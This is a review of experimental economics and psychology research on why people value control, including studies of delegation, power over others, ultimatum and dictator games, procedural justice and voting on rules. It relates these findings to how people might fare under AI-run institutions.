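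About 28 per cent of participants behaved in this second way and showed no concern for the resulting payments. They gave up more than a tenth of their possible earnings to set B's pay, but gave up nothing to bring about the same result without setting it themselves. Including those who also cared about the outcome, about 36 per cent valued power. Those who wanted only power chose amounts for B across almost the whole range, so they were not reliably kind or cruel.

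This taste nearly disappeared when A's partner was a charity instead of another participant, although A had the same amounts to choose from, so people probably weren't paying for the pleasure of picking a number. It also disappeared when A could pay only to have a computer set B's pay at random. This helps explain the earlier findings, since people who will pay to decide someone's income may not care about affecting its odds.

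Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, removed the decision-maker's own earnings from the choice. They recruited 1,800 people online in six countries. Each participant first chose between ways of dividing points between two strangers, such as 2,000 each or 3,000 for one and a smaller amount for the other. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until the participant found the two divisions equally good. The participant could then pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or let another participant choose.

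Of the 1,514 people whose point of indifference could be identified, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, giving up an average of 8.2 per cent of the money they had been given. Another 39.8 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. The average amount people would give up to choose, over everyone, was 2.5 per cent. The experiment does not completely separate the desire for power from the pleasure of making a decision, because someone who likes carrying out her own choices could enjoy dividing strangers' money without caring about the influence it gives her. The charity result suggests that influence over people matters too, but it comes from a different game.

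People who paid more to decide for others put less weight on equality between the strangers. They were also more likely to approve of government by a strong leader or the army, and less likely to call democracy a good way to govern. So wanting power over others is different from wanting an equal say, and people who want more of one may even want less of the other.

### Insisting on one's own answer

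Some people also want a good result to be their own work. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, gave students in Paderborn a logic puzzle with a bonus for solving it. A second participant, the observer, could pay to replace the student's answer with the correct one, without knowing whether the student had already solved the puzzle. The student learned whether her answer was right, then decided whether she would pay 10 cents to have it count if the observer replaced it. A student who had solved the puzzle would receive the bonus either way, because the two answers were identical.

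Of the 225 students who had solved it, 21.8 per cent paid to reject the help. In the later sessions, which offered a range of prices, those who rejected help were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about a quarter of the bonus.

Lübbecke and Schnedler varied what the observer would learn, to test whether students rejected his help in order to impress him. When he learned only whether a student had rejected his help, 24.4 per cent rejected it. The figure was 26.3 per cent when he also learned that her answer was correct, so that she no longer needed to prove her ability. It fell to 14.1 per cent (10 out of 71 students) when he learned that her answer was correct but not whether she had rejected his help. They conclude that some students wanted the observer to know that the answer was their own, and that others wanted it to be their own even if nobody found out. The drop is only borderline significant.

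Some students may also have rejected help out of confusion. To estimate how often students made careless mistakes, Lübbecke and Schnedler gave them the option of paying 10 cents for an identical payment, and only about 3.5 per cent took it. But 10 of the 77 students with a wrong answer (13 per cent) rejected help and so lost their bonus, a share close to the 14.1 per cent attributed to a pure taste for authorship. The instructions also called the help "interference" and asked students whether they wanted to "resist" it, which may have encouraged some to do so. The result shows that a minority will reject help at a small cost, but the share who do so purely for authorship could be much smaller than 14 per cent.

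### Teams that agree and teams that quarrel

People often make decisions together, which could weaken their wish to keep control of them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, used the Zurich method with 60 individual principals and 30 teams of two, whose members could chat and had to agree on every decision. The premium was 17.0 per cent for individuals, almost exactly the Zurich figure, and 17.6 per cent for teams.

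The premium differed widely between teams. After the experiment, Buffat and colleagues asked team members whether they had felt excluded or had given up at some point. In the 21 teams where both members answered no to both questions, the average premium was 8.6 per cent, and in four of the ten games it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the other nine teams, where at least one member answered yes, the premium was 38.7 per cent.

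People who feel heard within a team may care less about keeping its decisions from outsiders. But the premium could also come first, if a member who badly wants control both refuses to delegate and quarrels with his partner. Or poor communication may lead to bad pricing. Members of the dissatisfied teams confirmed a first proposal without chatting in 33.3 per cent of cases, against 9.5 per cent in the others. We cannot tell which explanation is right from nine teams sorted by their own answers after the event. Each member also had a veto, unlike a citizen in a large society.

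### Why some people would rather not choose

Across these experiments, a minority paid to avoid control, including 27.1 per cent of the online participants in Freundt and colleagues' gamble experiment. One reason may be that people are torn between options. Agranov and Ortoleva, whose participants sometimes paid for a coin toss, also asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it was being repeated. Most changed their answer at least once, mainly when neither option was clearly better. They seem to have deliberately wanted to mix the options.

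Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute such behaviour to responsibility aversion. A person may regret an option more if she picked it herself than if a coin picked it. Some of the German university applicants they studied submitted contradictory rankings of their preferred universities and so left the result partly to chance. The stakes were much higher than in a laboratory, but some applicants may have misunderstood the procedure.

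Handing over a decision can also shift the blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one participant either divide money fairly or unfairly, or delegate the decision to someone else. The recipients could then pay to punish either of them. They mostly punished whoever made the final choice, and participants delegated much more often when punishment was possible. This is an instrumental reason to give up control, since avoiding punishment saves the person money.

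The 18.8 per cent who paid to avoid dividing money between strangers may simply have disliked being responsible for others. Blame cannot explain their choice, because Gomez-Martinez and Herz kept the choices private. Edelson and colleagues tested whether people avoid such responsibility in *Computational and Neurobiological Foundations of Leadership Decisions* (2018). Participants could decide on a risky option themselves or leave the decision to their group. Most left it to the group more often when the result would affect everyone's earnings than when it would affect only their own. Edelson and colleagues concluded that people want to be more certain before they decide for others, and that those who need less extra certainty tend to score higher on leadership measures.

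These people chose to give up a particular decision, usually a difficult one, and kept all their others, so their choices don't mean that they would accept having no control at all.

### What the motives imply for the five kinds of control

If self-reliance is the main motive, people could keep much of what they value about control in a world run by AI, because they could still make their own choices in private life. But the principals in the French and Japanese experiments ran projects whose success depended on their own effort. If AI systems do all the important work, people will have fewer projects of that kind, and private choices, such as where to go on holiday, may not replace them.

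The wish not to be overruled is a greater threat to the bargain. Most participants in Cologne were averse to interference, and this aversion would extend to an AI's decisions if people felt that someone was overruling them. But people in France and Japan paid to keep a project from a bot as well as from another person, so the objection does not depend entirely on another person being involved.

Only a minority of people strongly want power over others, and the rest might hardly miss it. That minority also matters because its members would have the most to gain from joining the few people who still direct the AI systems.

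These experiments provide little evidence on whether people want a say in collective decisions. The work on authorship comes closest, but one voter among millions is not the author of a result in the way that a student who solves a puzzle alone is the author of the answer. The results from the teams in Cologne suggest that people may be more relaxed about a shared decision when they feel included in it, but those teams were pairs.

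The students in Paderborn had the power to refuse, and about a fifth paid to use it, but refusing changed neither their own bonus nor the observer's. Outside the laboratory, people usually refuse in order to stop something or to get better terms, and bargaining experiments are a better test of how much they will pay for that.

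## Bargaining experiments in which people refuse unfair but profitable offers

Economists use the ultimatum game to study refusals in bargaining. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. So if the proposer offers her $2 out of $10, she can give up $2 to stop him from getting $8.

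If both players care only about money, she will accept any offer above zero, since even a cent is more than nothing. He knows this, so he will offer a cent. She has no reason to build a reputation for toughness, because the players are usually anonymous and don't expect to face each other again.

### What people offer and what they refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, first ran the game with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When experienced players played a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*.

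Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. The sums were mostly small, and half the results came from games with $10 or less to divide.

The rejection rate is this low mainly because proposers seldom make very low offers, which responders often refuse. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* reports that about half of responders in industrialised societies reject offers of 20 per cent or less, and *Social preferences across different populations* reports that a majority do.

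Refusing low offers is not universal. When Henrich (2000) played the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, offers averaged only 26 per cent, and responders accepted nearly all of them. Local custom therefore seems to partly shape which offers people find insulting. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that refusal rates varied by region, but a country's average income, income inequality and score on a scale of how readily people accept unequal power did not explain the differences.

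Responders also seem more willing to reject a low offer in advance than when they face it. In studies where they stated the lowest offer they would accept before seeing the real one, rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher than in studies where they responded to an actual offer.

### A model of disliking unequal shares

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained these refusals by assuming that people dislike being worse off than the other player. Suppose the responder's share of the money is s, which is less than one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so he is ahead of her by 1 − 2s. The model subtracts this gap from her share, after multiplying it by a number α that stands for how much she minds being behind:

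value of accepting = s − α(1 − 2s)

Rejecting is worth zero, since both players get nothing and neither is ahead. She therefore rejects whenever the value of accepting is below zero, which is when

s < α / (1 + 2α)

If α is 0.5, she rejects any share below 25 per cent, and if α is 1, any share below one third. Suppose there is $10 to divide and her α is 1. An offer of $3 leaves her $4 behind and is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, so she refuses it. An offer of $3.50 leaves her $3 behind and is worth 50 cents, so she accepts. She never rejects an even split, however large α is.

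Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α to fit earlier ultimatum experiments. They assumed that α is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for another 30 per cent, 1 for another 30 per cent, and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent. With these values, 70 per cent of responders would reject an offer of a fifth of the money, 40 per cent would reject three tenths, and 10 per cent would reject four tenths. This roughly matches the observed pattern, but it is weak support for the model because they chose the values to produce that match.

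A better test of the model is a prediction that wasn't built into it. If the sum to divide is M dollars, both the responder's share and the gap grow in proportion to M, so the value of accepting is M × [s − α(1 − 2s)]. Changing M can't change the sign of this value, so someone who rejects $2 out of $10 should also reject $200,000 out of $1 million.

### Raising the stakes

Other theorists expected people to accept unfair offers when the sums grew. The economist Lester Telser treated fairness as something people buy with the money they refuse, so they buy less of it as the price rises. In Matthew Rabin's model of fairness, the satisfaction of repaying unkindness is limited but the satisfaction of money is not, so people always accept a large enough sum.

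Experimenters could test high stakes cheaply where wages were low. For *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), Cameron ran the game in 1994 with students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Each pair first divided 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50. Players then got new partners and, depending on their group, divided 5,000 rupiah again, 40,000, or 200,000, which was about three times what a student spent in a month. The group that stayed at 5,000 rupiah showed how much behaviour changed with practice alone.

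Proposers did not offer a smaller share when the sum grew. In the second round, responders rejected 31 per cent of offers at the lowest stake, 9 per cent at the middle one and 10 per cent at the highest. Cameron estimated that a responder was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the same share at the highest stake than at the lowest. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 29 to 37 pairs and a joint test across the three stakes found no reliable difference. One responder turned down 41,000 rupiah, about as much as he spent in a month.

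*The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reviews dozens of similar experiments, including one by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth in Slovakia and one by Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) in eight Indian villages. The Indian experiment had by far the largest sums, up to 1,600 hours' wages. In the instructions, the experimenters also explained to proposers why a responder who wanted money should accept almost anything. Proposers rarely make low offers unprompted, and the experimenters needed low offers to see whether responders would refuse them. With these instructions, 88 per cent of offers were below 30 per cent of the sum.

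The table shows how often responders refused. It converts wages into time by counting eight hours as a day and 160 hours as a month.

| Experiment | Sum to divide | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Slonim and Roth, Slovakia | 2.5 hours' wages | 17% |
| | 12.5 hours' wages | 12% |
| | About a week and a half's wages | 9% |
| Cameron, Indonesia (second round) | About two days' spending | 31% |
| | About two and a half weeks' spending | 9% |
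| | About three months' spending | 10% |
| Andersen and colleagues, India | 1.6 hours' wages | 46% |
| | Two days' wages | 36% |
| | One month's wages | 20% |
| | Ten months' wages | 0% |

The rows are comparable within each country but much less so between countries, because the Indian responders received much lower offers. In Slovakia, the difference between stakes appeared only after players had repeated the game several times.

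The Indian figures in the table cover only the groups the experimenters labelled "no wealth". Blog notes on the whole experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), give one rejection in 24 offers at the highest stake and a rejection rate of more than a quarter at about a month's income. One refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a fifth. But the fall from nearly half to almost none is too large to be due to chance, and it contradicts the simple Fehr–Schmidt model.

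The sums that people refused help explain why. At the second-highest Indian stake, an offer of 20 per cent was worth four days' wages, and a sizeable minority turned down offers of about that size. At the highest stake, an offer of only 10 per cent was worth a month's wages. Villagers sometimes gave up several days' earnings by refusing an offer, but hardly anyone would give up a month's or more.

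People still care much more about their share than about the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that enlarging the sum by 48 per cent reduced rejections only as much as raising the share offered by one percentage point. An offer of 40 per cent of their average sum, $37, is worth $14.80. The larger sum would raise that to $21.90 and the extra percentage point would raise it to $15.17, so about $7 extra from a larger sum has the same effect on rejections as 37 cents extra from a larger share.

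*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, by Rotella, Larney and Barclay, later pooled 31 experiments on stakes with 3,233 participants, because many of the individual studies were too small to detect an effect. But it analysed only offers. The evidence on refusing very large sums still comes from a handful of experiments, mainly the Indian one.

Cameron also ran a version with imaginary money. Responders accepted only about half of the offers, and in the first round they were 26 percentage points more likely to reject a given share than when the money was real. Raising the imaginary stake fortyfold made no reliable difference. This is a reason to doubt people's survey answers when they say no amount of money would make them accept an unfair deal.

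Wealth might have the opposite effect to stakes. Richard Thaler suggested in 1988 that the smallest offer a person will accept rises with her wealth, because richer people can better afford to resist injustice. If he is right, people made rich by AI might refuse offers that a poor villager would accept.

### When nobody intended the offer to be unfair

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may dislike having less than the proposer, or she may dislike how he treated her. The Fehr–Schmidt model includes only the first motive. Experimenters can tell the two apart by keeping the split the same and changing who or what chose it.

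Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked participants for the smallest part of $10 they would accept. They demanded $2.91 on average when the person who would keep the rest chose the split, but only $1.20 when a random device chose it, although another participant still received the rest. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, these minimums correspond to an α of about 0.7 and 0.16, respectively. The model treats α as a fixed personal trait, so it can't explain why α should drop when a random device replaces a person.

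In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher varied what else a human proposer could have offered. When he offered 2 points out of 10 but could have offered 5, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer. When 2 was the only offer he could make, 18 per cent rejected it, and when his only alternative was to offer nothing, 9 per cent did. The 18 per cent refused an unequal split that nobody chose, and the additional 26 percentage points were a response to his passing over a fair offer.

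In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people respond to offers in a brain scanner. The responders accepted even splits, and they rejected offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they believed the offers came from a person rather than a computer. This is weaker evidence about intentions than Blount's, because rejecting a computer's offer takes money from no one else. A responder may accept it because there is no one to punish and no one who ends up richer than she does.

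The effect of higher stakes also depends on whether a person or a computer makes the offer. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2014) with 28 people in China, raising the sum a hundredfold made responders more willing to accept unfair offers from people but not from computers. Karagözoğlu and Urhan take this to mean that money overcomes a sense of unfairness only in dealings between people. The sample was small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

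Unlike a random device, an AI system can follow a policy that people can change. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool gave responders offers from people or from an AI, and told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. Over five experiments, people who believed this changed their answers to teach the AI to make fair offers. They did so even when they would not benefit from the training themselves, and many continued after their answers had stopped training the AI. They gave up money to influence how a machine would treat others, which is closer to wanting a say than anything in the standard game.

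People may also be harder on an AI that acts for somebody. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions*, had 3,552 people play several games online, including the ultimatum game. Participants behaved less fairly and cooperated less when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions, although the other player still received the money. So people's tolerance of unfair offers from a roulette wheel may not extend to an AI that makes decisions for its owner. A later section covers how people react when an AI official divides money between them.

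### Refusing when it hurts only oneself

In the impunity game, the responder can still reject the offer, but the proposer keeps his share whatever she does. If he offers her $2 out of $10 and she refuses, she gets nothing and he still gets $8. Refusing no longer punishes him, and it widens the gap between them.

Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, nobody should refuse an offer above zero in this game. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her, as before. Rejecting leaves her with nothing and him with 1 − s, which is worth −α(1 − s) to her. Accepting is therefore better by s + αs, which is positive for any offer above zero. With an α of 1 and an offer of 20 per cent, accepting is worth −0.4 and rejecting −0.8.

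Early results supported this. In *Anonymity versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick (1995) found that responders hardly ever refused offers when refusing could not hurt the proposer. They concluded that the wish to punish explains most rejections in the ordinary game.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment*, found that 60 to 70 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and 30 to 40 per cent still did so in the impunity game, where a rejection does not reduce the proposer's payoff. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so these responders were not trying to send him a message. Yamagishi and colleagues think that anger commits people to acting with integrity, even when this costs them money and nobody sees it.

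The two experiments give very different estimates of how many people refuse on principle, and no later work mentioned here settles the question. Yamagishi and colleagues' results suggest that about half of ordinary rejections would still happen if refusing could not punish the proposer, while Bolton and Zwick's suggest that almost none would. Both experiments used small sums, and nobody has offered people months of income in an impunity game. The Indian villagers accepted unfair offers at high stakes even though refusing would have punished the proposer, so it would be surprising if many people refused when it would not.

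These private refusals resemble the choices of the students who paid to have their own puzzle answer count. In each case, a person gives up a little money to avoid taking part in something she objects to, and keeps control only of her own conduct.

### When nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the division. Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in a study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan review, found that 65 per cent of proposers offered at least half of $5 in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, only 21 per cent gave that much, and 36 per cent gave nothing.

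In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, dictators gave away 28 per cent on average. Some people are generous without being forced to be, since 64 per cent of dictators gave something. But proposers in ultimatum games offer more, 40 per cent on average, because they know that a stranger can refuse.

We can use these averages to estimate what the power to refuse is worth in money. Out of $10, a dictator's recipient gets $2.83 on average. Proposers offer a responder $4.04, but responders reject 16.2 per cent of offers. If a responder rejected offers regardless of size, she would end up with about $3.39. In fact she mostly rejects low ones, so she gets somewhat more. Having a veto therefore raises her income by at least a fifth, even after subtracting the money she loses by using it. This estimate is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. But it means that much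 of the value of a veto is instrumental, and a responder benefits from having one even if she never has to use it.

### Dislike of unfairness or a wish for control

None of these experiments was designed to measure the value of control, and the usual results fit other motives better. Responders almost always accept an even split, although the proposer alone set the terms. If they refused low offers because they resented someone else deciding their pay, they should sometimes refuse fair offers too. They mostly object to a bad offer from a person who could have made a better one. A smaller number also object to the unequal share itself, even when nobody is to blame for it.

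One could object that being treated badly and being powerless are hard to separate. A low offer shows the responder that the proposer thinks he can get away with it, and rejecting it proves him wrong. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* similarly describes refusal as a trade-off between money and social considerations such as reputation and the enforcement of fairness. On this view, responders care about their position relative to the proposer, and an even split satisfies them because it treats them as equals.

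The two explanations predict different reactions to a generous ruler. People who mind only bad treatment should be content with someone who decides everything and shares fairly, while people who mind their inferior position should be only partly satisfied by generous payments. The ultimatum game can't settle this, because its responder can always veto the split. A dictator game in which the recipient could pay for a veto before learning the split would be a better test. If she paid more than the veto could be expected to earn her, the excess would be the kind of control premium that Bartling and colleagues measured.

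Refusal rates are also little help in understanding people who have no veto. Recipients in a dictator game cannot reject anything, so the refusal rate is zero however angry they are. Even recipients in an impunity game have more power, since they can at least decline their own share. To learn what people without a veto think of a decision, researchers have to ask them or watch what they do afterwards.

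## Experiments on fair procedures and having a voice

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people what they think of decisions that others make for them. People care a lot about how the decision was made, even when the result goes against them. Procedural fairness is the perceived fairness of that process, as distinct from the fairness of the result.

A government run by AI systems could hold hearings, answer every letter and explain every decision without letting people change any of its decisions. This might satisfy people if they mainly want fair treatment and somebody who listens, but it would not if they want power.

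### Control over the process and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research with experiments on legal disputes, published in 1975. MacCoun's (2005) review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them. They avoided words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students would not favour the courts they knew. A strong majority thought it fairest for advocates to present each side's case and a neutral third party to decide. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges investigate cases themselves. People in Asian countries tend to divide their support between this procedure and mediation.

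Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, and decision control is the power to shape the outcome directly.

| Procedure | Who has process control | Who has decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The two sides | The two sides |
| Mediation | The two sides and a mediator | The two sides |
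| Trial with advocates | The two sides | A judge |
| Investigation by an official | The official | The official |

The students' favourite procedure gives the two sides process control but no decision control. Thibaut and Walker thought the reason was instrumental: someone who must leave the decision to a judge can still improve her chances by arguing her case well. If that is the whole explanation, people should value a chance to speak only as much as it lets them influence the outcome, and not at all when it cannot affect anything.

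### Speaking when the decision is already final

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this idea in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students did a simulated job, and the experimenter decided how much work they had to do. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three groups.

- One group had no chance to say what a reasonable workload would be.
- In another, the experimenter described a demanding schedule as his tentative decision and asked for the students' views. He then announced a schedule closer to what they had suggested.
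- In the last, he announced the demanding schedule, told the students that it was final, and invited their comments anyway. After listening, he calmly repeated his decision.

Students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still judged it significantly fairer than those who never spoke.

These students are the key case because the experimenter had told them that nothing they said could lighten their workload. If people valued a voice only for its influence, these students should have judged the procedure no fairer than the silent group did, and perhaps less fair, since asking for comments on a final decision could look like a sham.

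However, the students who spoke too late to matter also felt they had more control than the silent group did. Some of them may have believed, despite what the experimenter had said, that speaking had done some good. Earlier correlational analyses by Earley and Lind (1987) suggested that a sense of control does not explain why having a voice makes procedures seem fairer, but the 1990 experiment cannot fully rule out that it does.

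The gap between the two groups that spoke does not measure the value of influence either, because the students who spoke early also got a better schedule. All three groups gave opinions, which cost them nothing, so the result does not measure what anyone would pay to be heard, as the control premium in the delegation experiments does for control.

### What being heard tells people about their standing

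Tom Tyler and Allan Lind offered an explanation that does not depend on people influencing the decision. People get a lot from belonging to a group, but belonging means letting others make decisions that could harm them. Tyler and Lind argue that people therefore look for signs of how the group and its authorities regard them. These include whether the decision-maker is neutral, whether they can trust him, and whether he treats them with politeness and respect, which signals their standing. An official who listens to someone shows her that she matters, even if he then decides against her.

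Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found support for this in two studies of how students in several countries judged ways of resolving disputes. Having a voice appeared to make a procedure seem fairer through these judgements about trust and standing. Standing was more closely tied to judged fairness among American than Japanese students. In other work that MacCoun reviews, having a voice mattered more to people who think it wrong for the powerful to be aloof, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

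If being heard matters as a sign of standing in a group, it should matter less to people who do not feel they belong. Huo and colleagues tested this in 1996 with union members of various ethnic backgrounds. Most were more willing to accept a supervisor's decision if they thought the procedure was fair, but those who identified strongly with a minority and only weakly with American society were not. So hearings held by an AI system might do little for people who see it, or the company that owns it, as an outsider.

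It also matters whether other people have a voice. In the experiments of *How do people react to negative procedures* (2005), participants reacted worst when an experimenter from outside their group denied them a voice but gave one to another participant who was also from outside their group. This is closer to a world in which a small elite still directs the AI systems than to one in which nobody does. People might resent losing their say much more if they saw others keep theirs.

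Lind and Kees van den Bos later proposed that people who do not know whether they can trust an authority use its procedures as evidence. In their experiments, having a voice mattered less when participants knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or knew what other people had received, though the effect rarely vanished. If they are right, hearings would matter most in the first years of rule by AI, and less once people had decades of experience with how it treated them.

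### Disputes with real money at stake

Judgements made in a laboratory have little consequence for the people making them, so it matters whether people act on them elsewhere. In the 1980s, New Jersey required people with small car-accident claims to go through an arbitration hearing, though they could reject the result and go to trial. Officials expected the programme to save time by replacing trials, but MacCoun and his colleagues found that cases took longer and that the share the two sides settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent. When asked why, those involved most often said that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money.

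They may have been partly flattering themselves, since a cheap hearing was also a chance to get more than the other side was offering. But a 1993 study by Lind and others, which covered similar hearings in federal courts in nine states, points the same way. Whether people accepted the arbitrator's award depended more on how fair they thought the hearing was than on the size of the award. On a common scale, the coefficients were 0.47 for fairness and 0.20 for size.

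Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans (2000) surveyed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. They found that how workers were treated during the dismissal was a better predictor of who would bring a legal claim than the amount the worker could expect to win. They estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

Fair treatment seems to change attitudes more than obedience. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. The coefficients for acceptance of the outcome were 0.46 for trust in the authorities, 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome. For compliance, they were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. They suggest that fear of punishment can make people comply whatever they think of the authorities.

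These are all correlations, and people who already support an authority may be quicker to call its procedures fair. MacCoun thinks the cause almost certainly runs in both directions, so a popular ruler would probably seem fair whatever procedures he used.

### Equal chances instead of a say

A procedure can seem fair without giving anyone a say. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Neither child influences the result, but both have the same chance.

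In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) tested whether people accept unequal results from a fair procedure. In one game, two players would both gain by agreeing but preferred different agreements. One player proposed an outcome, which the other could accept or reject. The researchers sometimes added an even split to the possible proposals, and sometimes a lottery that gave both players the same chance of the better result. Adding the lottery led to much the same pattern of acceptances and rejections as adding the even split.

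In another game, a random draw chose the offer instead of a person. Bolton and colleagues found that responders accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased. To use invented numbers, a responder who draws $2 out of $10 is more likely to accept it if she had an equal chance of drawing $8 than if the draw had a 90% chance of giving her $2.

This is hard to explain with the theories from the ultimatum game. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting $2 is worth the same to her after either draw, because her share and the gap between the players are the same. She also cannot blame a proposer for passing over a fairer offer, because no proposer chose the offer she got. She seems to care about the chance she had as well as what she got.

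However, in two experiments reported in *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2020), most participants did not choose a lottery when they could tell themselves that the alternative was not random. Bouacida and Foucart were also able to design a procedure that people found more acceptable than the lottery even though it had the same payoffs, so the label matters as well as the odds.

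A lottery also needs the agreement of those who could win without one. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, participants competing for a prize they could not divide could choose to settle the contest by a fair coin flip. Having this option reduced conflict, especially when the two sides were evenly matched. A much stronger side gives up its advantage by accepting even odds, so people who controlled powerful AI systems would have little reason to draw lots with everyone else.

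### Voting on the rules

Voting gives people some decision control, and several studies suggest that people follow rules better when they have it. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and tax evasion is lower in the Swiss cantons where citizens participate more in government. But people who vote for a rule may be those who would have followed it anyway.

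Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the two. They put participants in groups of four, in which random pairs repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, worth a dollar. If both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. Defecting therefore earned a player more whatever the other player did.

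After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. Cooperating then became the better reply to a partner who cooperated, but it was still risky. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays more only when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. The fine works only if players are nearly certain that their partners will cooperate.

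Everyone voted on whether to impose the fine, but a computer then ignored the votes of some groups at random and decided for them by chance. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40 per cent larger when the group had chosen it.

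Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the data with a method that does not use the votes of the overruled groups. In the first round after the vote, 70 per cent of players cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, and 47.9 per cent in groups that got it from the computer. But people who had voted for the fine cooperated 80 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for those who had voted against it. Supporters of the fine made up 75 per cent of the groups that chose it and only 53.1 per cent of all voters. If the groups that chose the fine had contained the usual mix, their cooperation rate would have been

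0.531 × 80 + 0.469 × 40 ≈ 61.2 per cent

This leaves an effect of 13.3 percentage points for voting itself, while about 9 points of the original gap came from differences between people who voted differently. The evidence for the 13.3 points is moderate. If voting had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100, and the cooperation rate for people who opposed the fine in groups that chose it comes from only 20 people.

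The same paper reports a new experiment that found no clear effect. Students at the University of York added up numbers for 20 minutes, either for a flat £8 or for 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on which scheme to use. Students whose groups voted for payment per answer solved 6.8 more sums than those who got this scheme from the computer. After the same correction, the gap shrank to 3.5 sums, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from voting.

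The results of the two experiments may differ because each student's pay in York depended only on her own work. In the game with the fine, cooperating made sense only for someone who expected others to cooperate too, and a vote may have made people more confident that they would. Learning what others wanted does not seem to explain the vote's effect, because in some of the overruled groups the experimenters told players whether a majority had voted for the fine, and this did not change how they behaved.

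Voting on rules would then be most useful where a society needs people to cooperate, such as in paying taxes, following water restrictions or sharing work. If AI systems did all the work, rulers would need less cooperation and would lose one practical reason to let people vote.

The votes in this experiment also had far more influence than a citizen's vote does. If the other three members were equally likely to vote either way, a player's vote would decide the result in three cases out of eight. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings apply best to small settings such as villages and firms.

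### Whether a voice pacifies

Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw a danger in their result. People judged a procedure to be fairer when they could comment, even though the experimenter had told them openly that their comments could not matter. The effect would probably be stronger if an authority hid this from them.

MacCoun develops this into a broader objection that authorities can use the appearance of a fair process as an easy way to make people accept unfair outcomes. He links this to the Marxist idea of "false consciousness", in which institutions keep people from seeing their real situation. In one case he describes, lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then accepted the settlement.

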